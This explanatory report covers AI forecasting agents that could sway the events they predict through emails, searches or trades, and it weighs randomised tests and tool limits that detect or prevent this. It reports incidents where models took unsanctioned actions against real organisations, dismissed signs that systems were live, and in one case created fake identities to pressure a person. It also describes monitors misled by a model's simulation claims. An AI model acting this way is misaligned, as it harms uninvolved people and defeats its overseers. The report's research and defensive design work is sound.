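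The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for the model Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result on its own, the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% of them as real. Anthropic also reran the model from just before it committed to a harmful plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model mentioned that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan about as often as before. It abandoned the plan only when a tool result included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet.

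Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was allowed. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute intentionally gave Mythos 5 internet access and switched off some safeguards for 43 tests. In nine of them, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute was also testing OpenAI models, and ABC News reports that one agent created fake online identities to pressure a person. Of these cases, this is the most like a forecaster writing to a councillor, because the agent tried to change a human decision.

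### When a replay has live tools

In a replay, the developer may tell the model that today is a past date. Suppose a developer replays last year's bridge vote and gives the forecaster an email tool that should return only stored replies. If someone mistakenly connects the tool to a real mail server, a serving councillor receives a message about the old vote. The message can't change last year's result, but it might affect her vote on a new proposal to reopen the bridge.

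The forecaster might see evidence of the mistake and misread it. According to Anthropic's July report, Mythos 5 saw the year 2026 on the systems it reached and took it as proof that the systems were staged. A forecaster told that it is March 2025 could likewise dismiss a reply dated 2026 as a flaw in the replay.

Training may make this more likely. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Training a forecaster on questions that have already been resolved could similarly lead it to assume that its research doesn't affect outcomes, because in training it never does, though nobody has tested this.

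Instructions can also become less effective during a long run. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to leave all other systems alone, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A forecaster may take dozens of steps after reading its instructions.

The models in these incidents had been told to break into a computer system, not to forecast anything, so none of the incidents shows a model trying to make a forecast come true. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. The incidents support a narrower concern, that a model may pursue its task through people and systems that nobody meant it to touch. If the task were to get the best Brier score, the same tendency could lead it to email the councillor.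 We can't estimate from these incidents how often that would happen, because they occurred in hacking exercises with safeguards removed.

### Why a good record cannot reveal influence

Suppose two forecasters each forecast 1,000 council votes that all appear to have a 50% chance of approval. The first finds reliable reports of how the councillors already intend to vote, from which it estimates a 90% chance of approval in half of the cases and 10% in the other half. The second finds no such reports, but its emails raise the chance of approval to 90% in half of the cases and lower it to 10% in the other half.

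Both forecasters give half of the votes a 0.9 probability of passing and the rest 0.1. Both are perfectly calibrated and have an expected Brier score of 0.09, and about 500 votes pass in each case. The forecasters differ only in what would have happened without their research, which cannot be learned by comparing forecasts with outcomes.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly argues that a predictor whose only goal is accuracy has an incentive to publish predictions that make the outcome "highly overdetermined", meaning hard to prevent.

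### A randomised test

To measure influence, researchers would have to compare events that a forecaster researched with similar events that it left alone. They could collect unresolved questions and randomly assign each to one of two groups. The forecaster would research the questions in one group with its usual tools and forecast the other group without any tools. The team would keep all the forecasts private so that outsiders could not react to them and affect the events.

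When the questions settle, the researchers would compare how often the events happened in each arm, ignoring the forecasts. If 52% happened in the arm with tools and 50% in the other, the best estimate is that the research raised the events' probability by two percentage points. Rasooly and Rozzi used the same logic when they placed random orders on Manifold.

Random assignment matters because forecasters choose whom to contact. A forecaster may send emails mainly about close votes, so comparing votes it emailed about with votes it didn't would mix the effect of the emails with differences that already existed between the votes. For the same reason, the analysis must count every question assigned to the arm with tools, including those on which the forecaster only searched.

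Experiments are usually designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If about half of the events would happen anyway, each arm of the experiment needs roughly 3.92/d² questions, where d is the change in probability to be detected.

| Change to detect | Questions per arm | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 | 19,600 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 3,140 |
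| 10 points | 390 | 780 |
| 23 points | 75 | 150 |

A batch of 150 questions could therefore reliably detect only a change of about 23 points or more. A trial with 390 questions per arm that found no difference would still have a margin of error of about seven points either way.

The effect may also be diluted because the forecaster sends emails on only some of the questions. If it sends one on a tenth of them, and each email changes a vote by 30 points, as in the earlier example, the average change is three points and the trial needs about 4,400 questions per arm. If each email has only the two-point effect that Nickerson and Rogers estimated for asking people a question about voting, the average change is 0.2 points and the trial needs about 980,000 questions per arm.

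A more efficient design would randomise the messages. The forecaster would research every question, and whenever it tried to send an email, the scaffold would decide at random, with equal odds, whether to deliver it. Detecting an effect of 30 percentage points would then require only about 44 emails in each arm. This design would measure only the influence of emails, not that of searches or orders.

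Market prices could also reduce the number of questions needed. Researchers would record a price for each question before assigning it to an arm, then compare how far outcomes in each arm differed from the prices. If the prices were as accurate as those in Afifi and colleagues' test, the study would need about 7,400 questions instead of 9,800.

A trial needs more questions when some of them are related. An email about the bridge might change a councillor's vote on a car park, so questions about the same council should go into the same arm. If such questions come in groups of five and outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.2, the trial needs 1.8 times as many questions, or about 17,600 per arm to detect a two-point change.

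### Pushes that cancel out

The randomised test can miss influence that works in both directions. If research raises the chance of some events by ten percentage points and lowers the chance of an equal number of others by the same amount, the expected share of events that happen stays the same.

Registering an expected direction for each question can solve this. Suppose the forecaster gives a probability without tools before each question is randomly assigned to an arm. Half of the events start with a 60% chance of happening and half with a 40% chance, and research pushes those chances to 70% and 30%. In both arms, 50% of the events happen. But the outcome favored by the first forecast happens 60% of the time without tools and 70% with them. About 350 questions per arm would be enough to detect that difference.

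This is the direction to expect from a forecaster that influences events to improve its Brier score, because it gains by moving probabilities away from one half. Accidental influence needs a different prediction. For example, asking a councillor whether she will attend might make her more likely to attend. The researchers should register their predictions before they see any outcomes, so that they can't choose a direction to fit the results. *Experimental evidence on price manipulability*, the registry entry for the Manifold experiment, states in advance that lasting effects would leave prices higher after random "Yes" bets than after "No" bets.

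For numerical outcomes, researchers can also compare the variance in the two arms. Suppose the forecasts concern attendance at public meetings, which has a standard deviation of 10 people. If research adds five people to half of the meetings and removes five from the other half, the average doesn't change, but the variance rises from 100 to 125. If attendance follows a bell curve, detecting this increase would take about 630 meetings per arm. If research instead added five people to every meeting, detecting the change in the average would take about 63 per arm.

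Influence can also reduce variance, for example if the forecaster steers attendance towards the number it forecast, so the test should look for a change in either direction. Comparing variance adds no information for yes-or-no questions, because the share of events that happen already determines the variance.

A difference between the arms would show that research changed events, but not why. To test for a motive, researchers could pay the forecaster for a yes on a random half of the questions and for a no on the other half. If it acts on its stake, more events should happen in the half where it is paid for a yes. For ethical reasons, researchers might try this first on simulated councillors, but the result might not carry over to real ones. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own simulations, in which its newest models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment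 was simulated.

### What tool logs can and cannot establish

A tool log records which tools the forecaster called, when, and with what content. It can show, for example, that the forecaster emailed a councillor at 10:04, before she announced her position and before the forecaster gave its probability. If a complete log contains only searches, the forecaster did not send an email or place a market order.

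Logs are a less reliable record of what reached the outside world. Chen and colleagues' measurements imply that one recorded page visit can produce six requests to a website, or none if the service has a stored copy of the page. A program that the model writes and runs may also contact sites without the log recording each visit.

It is hard to be sure that a search of transcripts has found every incident. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, using an automated first stage to select 9.2 million for a Claude model to review, and found no other case as serious. The affected organisations may not notice incidents either. When Anthropic contacted two of them in July, neither had detected the activity.

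Auditors also have to decide how much weight to give the model's own reasoning. In the Mythos 5 incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the monitor accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But in the internal research model's case, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm in its reasoning. An audit of a forecaster should therefore examine the log both with and without the reasoning.

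Asking the model afterwards is no more dependable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to a standard follow-up question and in 27% when the question was described as a private note.

Even a perfect log can't show how the councillor would have voted without the email. Nor can it show whether the forecaster sent the email to learn her intentions or to change them, since the same words can do both. Researchers could get some evidence of the forecaster's purpose by rerunning the model from a point in the log before it sent the email. They could tell it that no reply will arrive before the forecast is due, and return a simulated confirmation instead of sending anything. The model would then have no reason to send the email for information, but might still send it to make the vote more predictable. It may also send it out of habit, so the researchers should run another version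 in which nobody will score the forecast. If the model sends the email more often when its forecast will be scored, that would suggest it is trying to influence the vote.

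## How forecasting systems restrict research

Measuring a forecaster's influence on events can take thousands of questions, but a developer can prevent much of that influence by limiting what the forecaster can do during its research. Many forecasting systems already have such limits, but their designers mostly added them to stop models from looking up the answers to settled questions during testing.

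Developers have to control what information a model receives to keep answers out of a test, and what it sends out to keep its research from affecting the event. Some designs control both, but many control only what the model receives.

### Why date filters fail

A developer who replays last year's bridge vote can have the search engine return only pages dated before the vote. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this precaution on 393 settled Metaculus questions. The researchers collected about 100 pages per question through Google's date filter, and did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model then graded how much each page revealed about events after the cutoff.

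For 41% of the questions, Google returned at least one page that revealed the answer, and for 71% it returned at least one that contained a major clue. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 55% and 81%.

The leaks had several causes. The owners of a missile database from 2017 had kept adding launches until 2023. The text of a 2016 article had not changed, but its list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. Some pages gave the wrong date for their last update. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a model could infer from the omission that no war had begun by 2024.

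These leaks make forecasters look much better than they are. On 93 questions, the model gpt-oss-120b had an average Brier score of 0.108 when it read pages with strong leaks and 0.242 when it read pages without any. The difference would be smaller across all questions, because El Lahib and colleagues chose these 93 after finding a page that revealed the answer to each. They also used the same model to grade the pages and to forecast, so it may have misread a page the same way both times.

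A date filter does not change the outgoing request. The search company still receives the query, and the council's server still receives the visit.

### How ForecastGym separates searching from forecasting

*ForecastGym* is a benchmark that records search results while its questions are still open and tests models on them later. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) began with 150 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026, all due to close within two weeks. They left out markets priced below 10% or above 90%, where little uncertainty remained.

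Every two days, a language model planned up to four searches per question. One looked for the rule and source that would settle the question, one for the latest news, one for how often similar events happen, and one for reasons the likely outcome might not happen. A program sent the same searches to four commercial services: Serper, Tavily, Parallel and Exa. If a service's results left a gap, the model could send that service up to two more searches. The program stored every result with its query and the time, and stopped collecting before the event happened.

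Once the outcomes were known, the models under test read the stored results offline, in date order. At each date, a model saw what one search service had returned, gave a probability, and wrote notes to read at the next date. The program hid results dated after the replay date. It also hid results that showed the question's market price, because a model could have copied it.

In a separate trading test, Gemini 3.8 Flash could see the market's prices and stake up to $1 at each date. A program filled its orders at the recorded price plus or minus half the gap between the buying and selling quotes, and charged Kalshi's fee. If closure contracts had a recorded price of 60 cents with quotes of 58 and 62, the model would pay 62 cents plus a fee of about 1.6 cents. No order reached an exchange, so the trades could not move the price. Ignoring price impact is reasonable for $1 stakes, but it would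 overstate the returns of a model that tried to buy thousands of contracts in a small market.

ForecastGym's collection stage still sent 14,377 live queries while the questions were open, about 96 per question. But the tested models did not choose these queries, and testing another model on the stored results sends no new ones. If a query did affect an event, every tested model would be forecasting the same altered outcome, so none could gain an advantage by causing it.

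Improving the planner could bring back the incentive to influence events. Tao and colleagues suggest using their analysis of missing evidence to design better queries for future rounds. If a developer chose the planner that led to the best forecasts on live questions, that choice could favor planners that influence the outcomes. The risk is small for a planner that can only search, but larger for one that can send emails.

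Tao and colleagues repeated their searches for 60 questions after the questions had settled, to check whether recording in advance was worth the effort. The table gives the share of questions for which the search results almost stated the outcome.

| Search results | Without a date filter | With a date filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, after settlement | 87% | 60% |
| Exa, after settlement | 90% | 92% |
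| Serper, after settlement | 73% | 43% |
| Tavily, recorded while the questions were open | 10% | Not needed |

Parallel had no suitable filter to test, and its results revealed the outcome for 90% of questions. The recorded results appeared to reveal the outcome for 10%, mostly because of facts that were already public, such as a review score that had passed the threshold, and mistakes by the model that looked for leaks. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080 with Exa's filtered results. The last market prices before the cutoff scored 0.176 across the benchmark's settled questions, so Gemini almost certainly got its score by reading answers.

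### Other ways to replay the past

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) cuts the tested model off from the live web. It replays January to March 2026 one day at a time and has agents forecast 330 events. An agent can run programs, read files and search 7.36 million stored news articles, but it sees only those published by the simulated date. FutureSim disables web search and commands such as curl, which could fetch a live page. Agents made between 500 and more than 4,000 tool calls in a run, so a single run with live tools could have produced a lot of web traffic.

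In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) built a similar barrier for a benchmark of engineering tasks. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no network connection. Its search and page tools run outside the sandbox and return pages from a snapshot of the web dated 1 October 2026. If the snapshot lacks a page, the tools do not fetch the live one.

The researchers also checked the snapshot service on 150 settled Polymarket questions. A model that used the service's results matched the market's Brier score. With only a publication-date filter, the model beat the market by 0.052, presumably because the filter let later information through. In 4 of 600 test sessions, the snapshot service returned content that was too recent or that the researchers could not date.

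According to El Lahib and colleagues, Bench to the Future, a 2025 benchmark from FutureSearch, returns only pages saved before a question resolved, but ranks them using live Google searches. Google therefore still receives the queries, although the websites' owners see no visits.

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a model search the live web and open pages as usual, but filters the results. A second language model, which is given the answer, removes anything that reveals it or that dates from after the cutoff. For example, it removed a result headed "Coventry 2-1 Leicester" for a question about a football match. With the filter on, five models' scores fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100. The filter did not affect outgoing traffic, and the team's own forecasting system made an average of 47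 tool calls per Polymarket question.

Murphy also uses live searches, with four defences against leaks. The search engine filters by date, a language model checks the content of each result, and the data tools return nothing from after the cutoff. The scaffold also blocks addresses that might show the answer, such as prediction-market pages, and returns an error message if the agent requests one.

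Blocking the resolution source could also reduce influence, because that page often belongs to the people who decide the event. But a list of blocked addresses can easily miss related pages. In the WorldAtlas example described earlier, Murphy's agent still opened a page on the site of the company that controlled the outcome.

Alur and colleagues let their agents choose what to search for but block the largest prediction-market sites, to measure what searching adds without the help of market prices. They note that Prophet Arena, a benchmark that uses live questions, instead gives every model a fixed set of news sources.

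Metaculus's benchmark series also uses live questions, but outside developers build the bots that answer them. In *One Shot Is Not Enough*, the bot's developer chose its search loop and step limit, so how much the bot could interact with the outside world depended largely on one developer.

| System | What the tested model uses | What reaches the live web | Main reason for the limit | Searches and visits it stops |
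|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastGym | Stored results and simulated trades | The planner's searches, before testing | Leaks and fair comparison | All by the tested model |
| FutureSim | Stored news and offline programs | Nothing | Leaks | All |
| OWE-Bench | A web snapshot | Nothing | Equal access on every test date | All |
| Bench to the Future | Stored pages | Search queries | Leaks | Page visits |
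| Agentic Time Machine | Filtered live web | Searches and visits | Leaks | None |
| Murphy's forecaster | Filtered live web and data tools | Searches and visits | Leaks | Visits to blocked addresses |
| AIA Forecaster | Live search | Searches | Keeping market prices out | Visits to market sites |
| Prophet Arena | News sources fixed by the benchmark | The benchmark's own collection | Same evidence for every model | Searches the model would choose |

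### Influence as a reason for the limits

The designers justify these limits mainly as ways to prevent leaks, make results repeatable and compare systems fairly, rather than as ways to stop agents from influencing events. Goel and colleagues come closest to addressing influence when they write that "a predictive setting ensures agents' actions cannot change the underlying environment". They value this because it lets them replay real events without simulating what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The statement is true of FutureSim because its events are over and its agents are offline, but it isn't true of forecasting in general, since an agent forecasting a council vote could influence the vote by emailing a councillor beforehand.

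Alur and colleagues mention in a footnote that predictions can influence outcomes, and warn that widespread AI forecasting could make financial markets harder to predict. Both points concern the effects of forecasts rather than of the research behind them. Bengio and colleagues' conditions on tool use do address influence through research, but they apply to a proposed design, not a working forecaster.

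Developers tend to drop limits designed to stop leaks when questions are live, because there is no answer to leak. Chai and colleagues say their filter is unnecessary for such questions, and they entered their system in the live FutureX competition without it. As of 17 June 2026, the system ranked first over eight weeks. The filter would not have reduced the system's influence on events. But a developer who stores pages only to prevent leaks also has no reason to keep doing so on live questions, whose outcomes research can still affect.

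### Limits that work on live questions

The strictest limit on a live question is to block all of the forecaster's outgoing requests. A separate program could collect evidence on the bridge every two days, as ForecastGym does, and the forecaster could read the stored results before the vote. The collector's searches would still reach the outside world, but the forecaster could not send a query or choose whom to contact. This removes the part of the research route that the forecaster controls, while the limits below only narrow it.

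Leaving out a mail tool or a trading account may not stop a forecaster from sending messages or trading, because general-purpose tools can make up for what is missing. If the forecaster can write and run programs on a computer with an internet connection, it can write one that submits a council's contact form. It can also submit the form through a full browser. The developer therefore has to block the connection as well as remove the mail tool.

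Cole and colleagues provide some evidence that this works. They reviewed all 2,912 runs behind their leaderboard and found that some agents had tried to download files from inside the sandbox, but every attempt failed. These agents were working on engineering tasks and had no reason to contact anyone, but the same barrier would stop a program that tried to send an email. Tools outside the sandbox remain a risk because they still have a network connection, unless they too use stored pages.

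**Restricting addresses.** The scaffold can refuse to open any address that did not appear in a search result. This stops a model from opening a made-up address that triggers an action on a badly designed website, such as one of the deletion links Fielding warns about. It also stops the model from revealing its notes to a website's owner by including them in an address. The model could still visit the council's agenda, because any search for the bridge would find it.

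Under this rule, the forecaster can't open the engineer's report if the agenda links to it but no search returns it. Letting the forecaster follow links from pages it has already read would solve that, but would also let it follow the trap links that Liang and colleagues used to work out what agents were researching.

**Sharing stored copies.** Chen and colleagues found that some AI services already use one copy of a page to answer several customers. A developer can do this deliberately by having the scaffold fetch the agenda once a day and give every run that copy. The council would then receive 31 visits in March, however many runs there are. The copy may be out of date, which matters more for a question that closes tonight than for one that closes in three weeks.

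**Rate limits.** Cole and colleagues allow each run 50 searches and 100 page requests, and Murphy allows ten steps. These limits control cost but not the total traffic to a website. If 300 runs each made 100 requests to the council's site, it would receive 30,000 requests. To protect the site, the developer would need a per-website limit that all runs share.

**Human approval.** A scaffold can hold each email or order until a person approves it. The reviewer could reject an email to one of the nine councillors but allow the same question to go to the council's press office, which has no vote. This works best when the danger is obvious from the message. A polite question about how someone plans to vote looks harmless, and a reviewer who sees one such email may not know that 299 other runs have written to the same person. The scaffold should therefore show the reviewer both the new message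 and a list of the people already contacted.

Limiting orders by the size of the market is safer than limiting them by the size of the trader's account. In the earlier example of a small market with b = 100, spending $2.02 would raise the price from 50 to 51 cents. A one-cent cap on price impact would allow that order but block any larger one, whereas the $1,500 limit in *Prediction Arena* would allow far larger orders. The cap should also apply to all copies of the forecaster combined, since ten copies that each moved the price by a cent could move it by ten cents.

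A developer who only wants to measure trading skill can use simulated orders on live questions too, but the forecaster would then learn nothing about how other traders respond to its orders.

### When "read-only" is only a label

Many developers connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for describing and calling tools. Since March 2025, the programs that provide the tools, called servers, have been able to attach four yes-or-no labels to each tool.

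| Label | What "yes" means | Assumed if the server gives no label |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not change its environment | No |
| Destructive | It may delete or overwrite things | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| Open-world | It deals with things outside a closed system | Yes |

The defaults are cautious, and a scaffold that accepts only tools explicitly labelled read-only will reject any tool whose maker left that label out. But in a post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains that all four labels are hints and are not guaranteed to describe a tool's behaviour accurately. An application must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a server it trusts. The project's documentation page *Class ToolAnnotations* gives the same warning and adds that applications should never decide whether to use a tool based on labels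 from an untrusted server.

Even a careful, honest developer might label a tool read-only when its use could affect an event. Suppose a tool called "ask an official" sends a question and returns the reply. Its developer may consider it a lookup tool because it changes no file or database, but the question could lead the official to change her mind. NASA's PUCCINI planner also depended on the accuracy of its action descriptions.

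The open-world label is more useful for this purpose. A tool that fetches the council's agenda and one that searches a stored collection are both read-only in the ordinary sense, but only the first is open-world, because it contacts someone else's server. If the labels are accurate, a scaffold can keep the forecaster's research offline by allowing only read-only tools that are not open-world.

Since the labels may be wrong, the developer also needs controls that don't depend on them. A mail account can be allowed to receive messages but not send them, and an exchange account to view prices but not trade. Any attempt to send a message or make a trade through a mislabelled tool would then fail.

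### The forecast route stays open

None of these limits prevents a published forecast from influencing the event. Even if a forecaster works offline from stored pages, the newspaper can print its forecast and the council can react to it. To prevent that, the developer has to control who sees the forecast.

Real orders are a partial exception, because other people can also infer the forecaster's view from the resulting price. Replacing them with simulated orders removes both the price impact and that signal. Changes to the question, such as Polymarket's move to averaged Bitcoin prices, protect the record from anyone's orders, but people can still react to a forecast.

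### What the limits cost in accuracy

Removing web search altogether usually makes forecasts worse. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life, with and without search. They measured skill as one minus the model's Brier score divided by the market's, so zero means the model did as well as the market. Search raised the average skill of all ten models, by between 0.14 and 0.59. If the market's Brier score were 0.15, those gains would lower a model's Brier score by roughly 0.02 to 0.09.

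The benefit of search depended heavily on the subject. Search improved skill by an average of 0.96 on macroeconomic questions and 0.39 on sport. On political questions, seven of the ten models did worse with search, and the average change was −0.08. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market on politics without search, with a skill of −0.005, but its skill fell to −0.484 with search. Lee and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, and each category had only 30 markets.

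Leaks probably inflate the overall gain, because Lee and colleagues used date-filtered search on markets that had already settled. The largest gains came just before the markets closed, when a page edited soon after the search cutoff could contain the answer. But real news also accumulates as an event approaches, so the figures don't show how much of these gains came from leaks.

Alur and colleagues avoided this problem by running their forecaster on live markets, 64 of which closed within the following days. The forecaster's Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, while the market scored 0.111. Without search, the forecaster did worse than it would have by answering 50% every time. The sample is small, and the gap between searching and not searching was much narrower in their test on settled questions (0.114 with search, 0.123 without). Still, the live result is strong evidence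 that a forecaster needs recent information.

A forecaster can benefit from information it did not collect itself. In ForecastGym, the models sent no queries, but stored results improved their forecasts. GPT-5.6 Terra's Brier score improved from 0.260 without this evidence to 0.217 with it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's improved from 0.300 to 0.218. The other models improved too, though not all of the gains were statistically significant.

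Letting a model choose its own searches seems to improve forecasts only a little more. Alur and colleagues compared a fixed procedure that wrote three queries at the start with agents that chose each query after reading earlier results. The agents improved the score from 0.1174 to 0.1140 with one search service and from 0.1217 to 0.1182 with another. However, the questions were already settled, so the freer searches may also have found more leaked answers.

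Even with the stored evidence, every model in ForecastGym did worse than the market. To find the causes, Tao and colleagues examined the worst cases, 111 forecasts on 49 questions where the models trailed the market by more than 0.1 in Brier score. They attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to missed public information as to misreading. The language model that judged the causes had access to the outcomes, so it may have overestimated how easy the missing facts were to recognise in advance.

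One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week when the canal's limits allowed at most 226. Every model read about the limits, but three still estimated a probability between 0.43 and 0.60, while the market's estimate was 0.06. Wider access to the web would not have corrected this misreading.

More often, the relevant fact was public but missing from the stored results, usually because a different search service had returned it or the planner had never looked for it. A developer can fix much of this without giving the forecaster any new powers. For a given question and date, four out of five web addresses were unique to one of the four search services, so combining results would give the forecaster far more to read. Tao and colleagues did not test combined results, but changing the service alone altered Gemini's score by up to 0.043. Most of that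 difference came from Serper, which did worse than the other three.

Filtering and hiding evidence can also deprive a forecaster of useful information. Murphy's leak filter removed about 30% of the results that a second model judged to be clean. Alur and colleagues improved their forecaster's score from 0.085 to 0.075 on one set of questions by giving it market prices, and Gemini's score in ForecastGym improved by 0.018 when the model had access to them. A developer may still want to hide prices, to test the forecaster's own judgement or to keep one copy of it from treating a price move caused by another copy's order as news.

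Some information was not on any page the search services had indexed. For a question about an album's first-week sales, all four services returned projections of at most 46,000 copies. The market probability of more than 50,000 was 99%, and the album sold 61,000. Sales-tracking data or an email to the record company might have supplied the missing information. The studies measure what search adds to a forecast, but not what messages or test orders would add, so a developer who withholds those tools can't yet say how much accuracy is lost.
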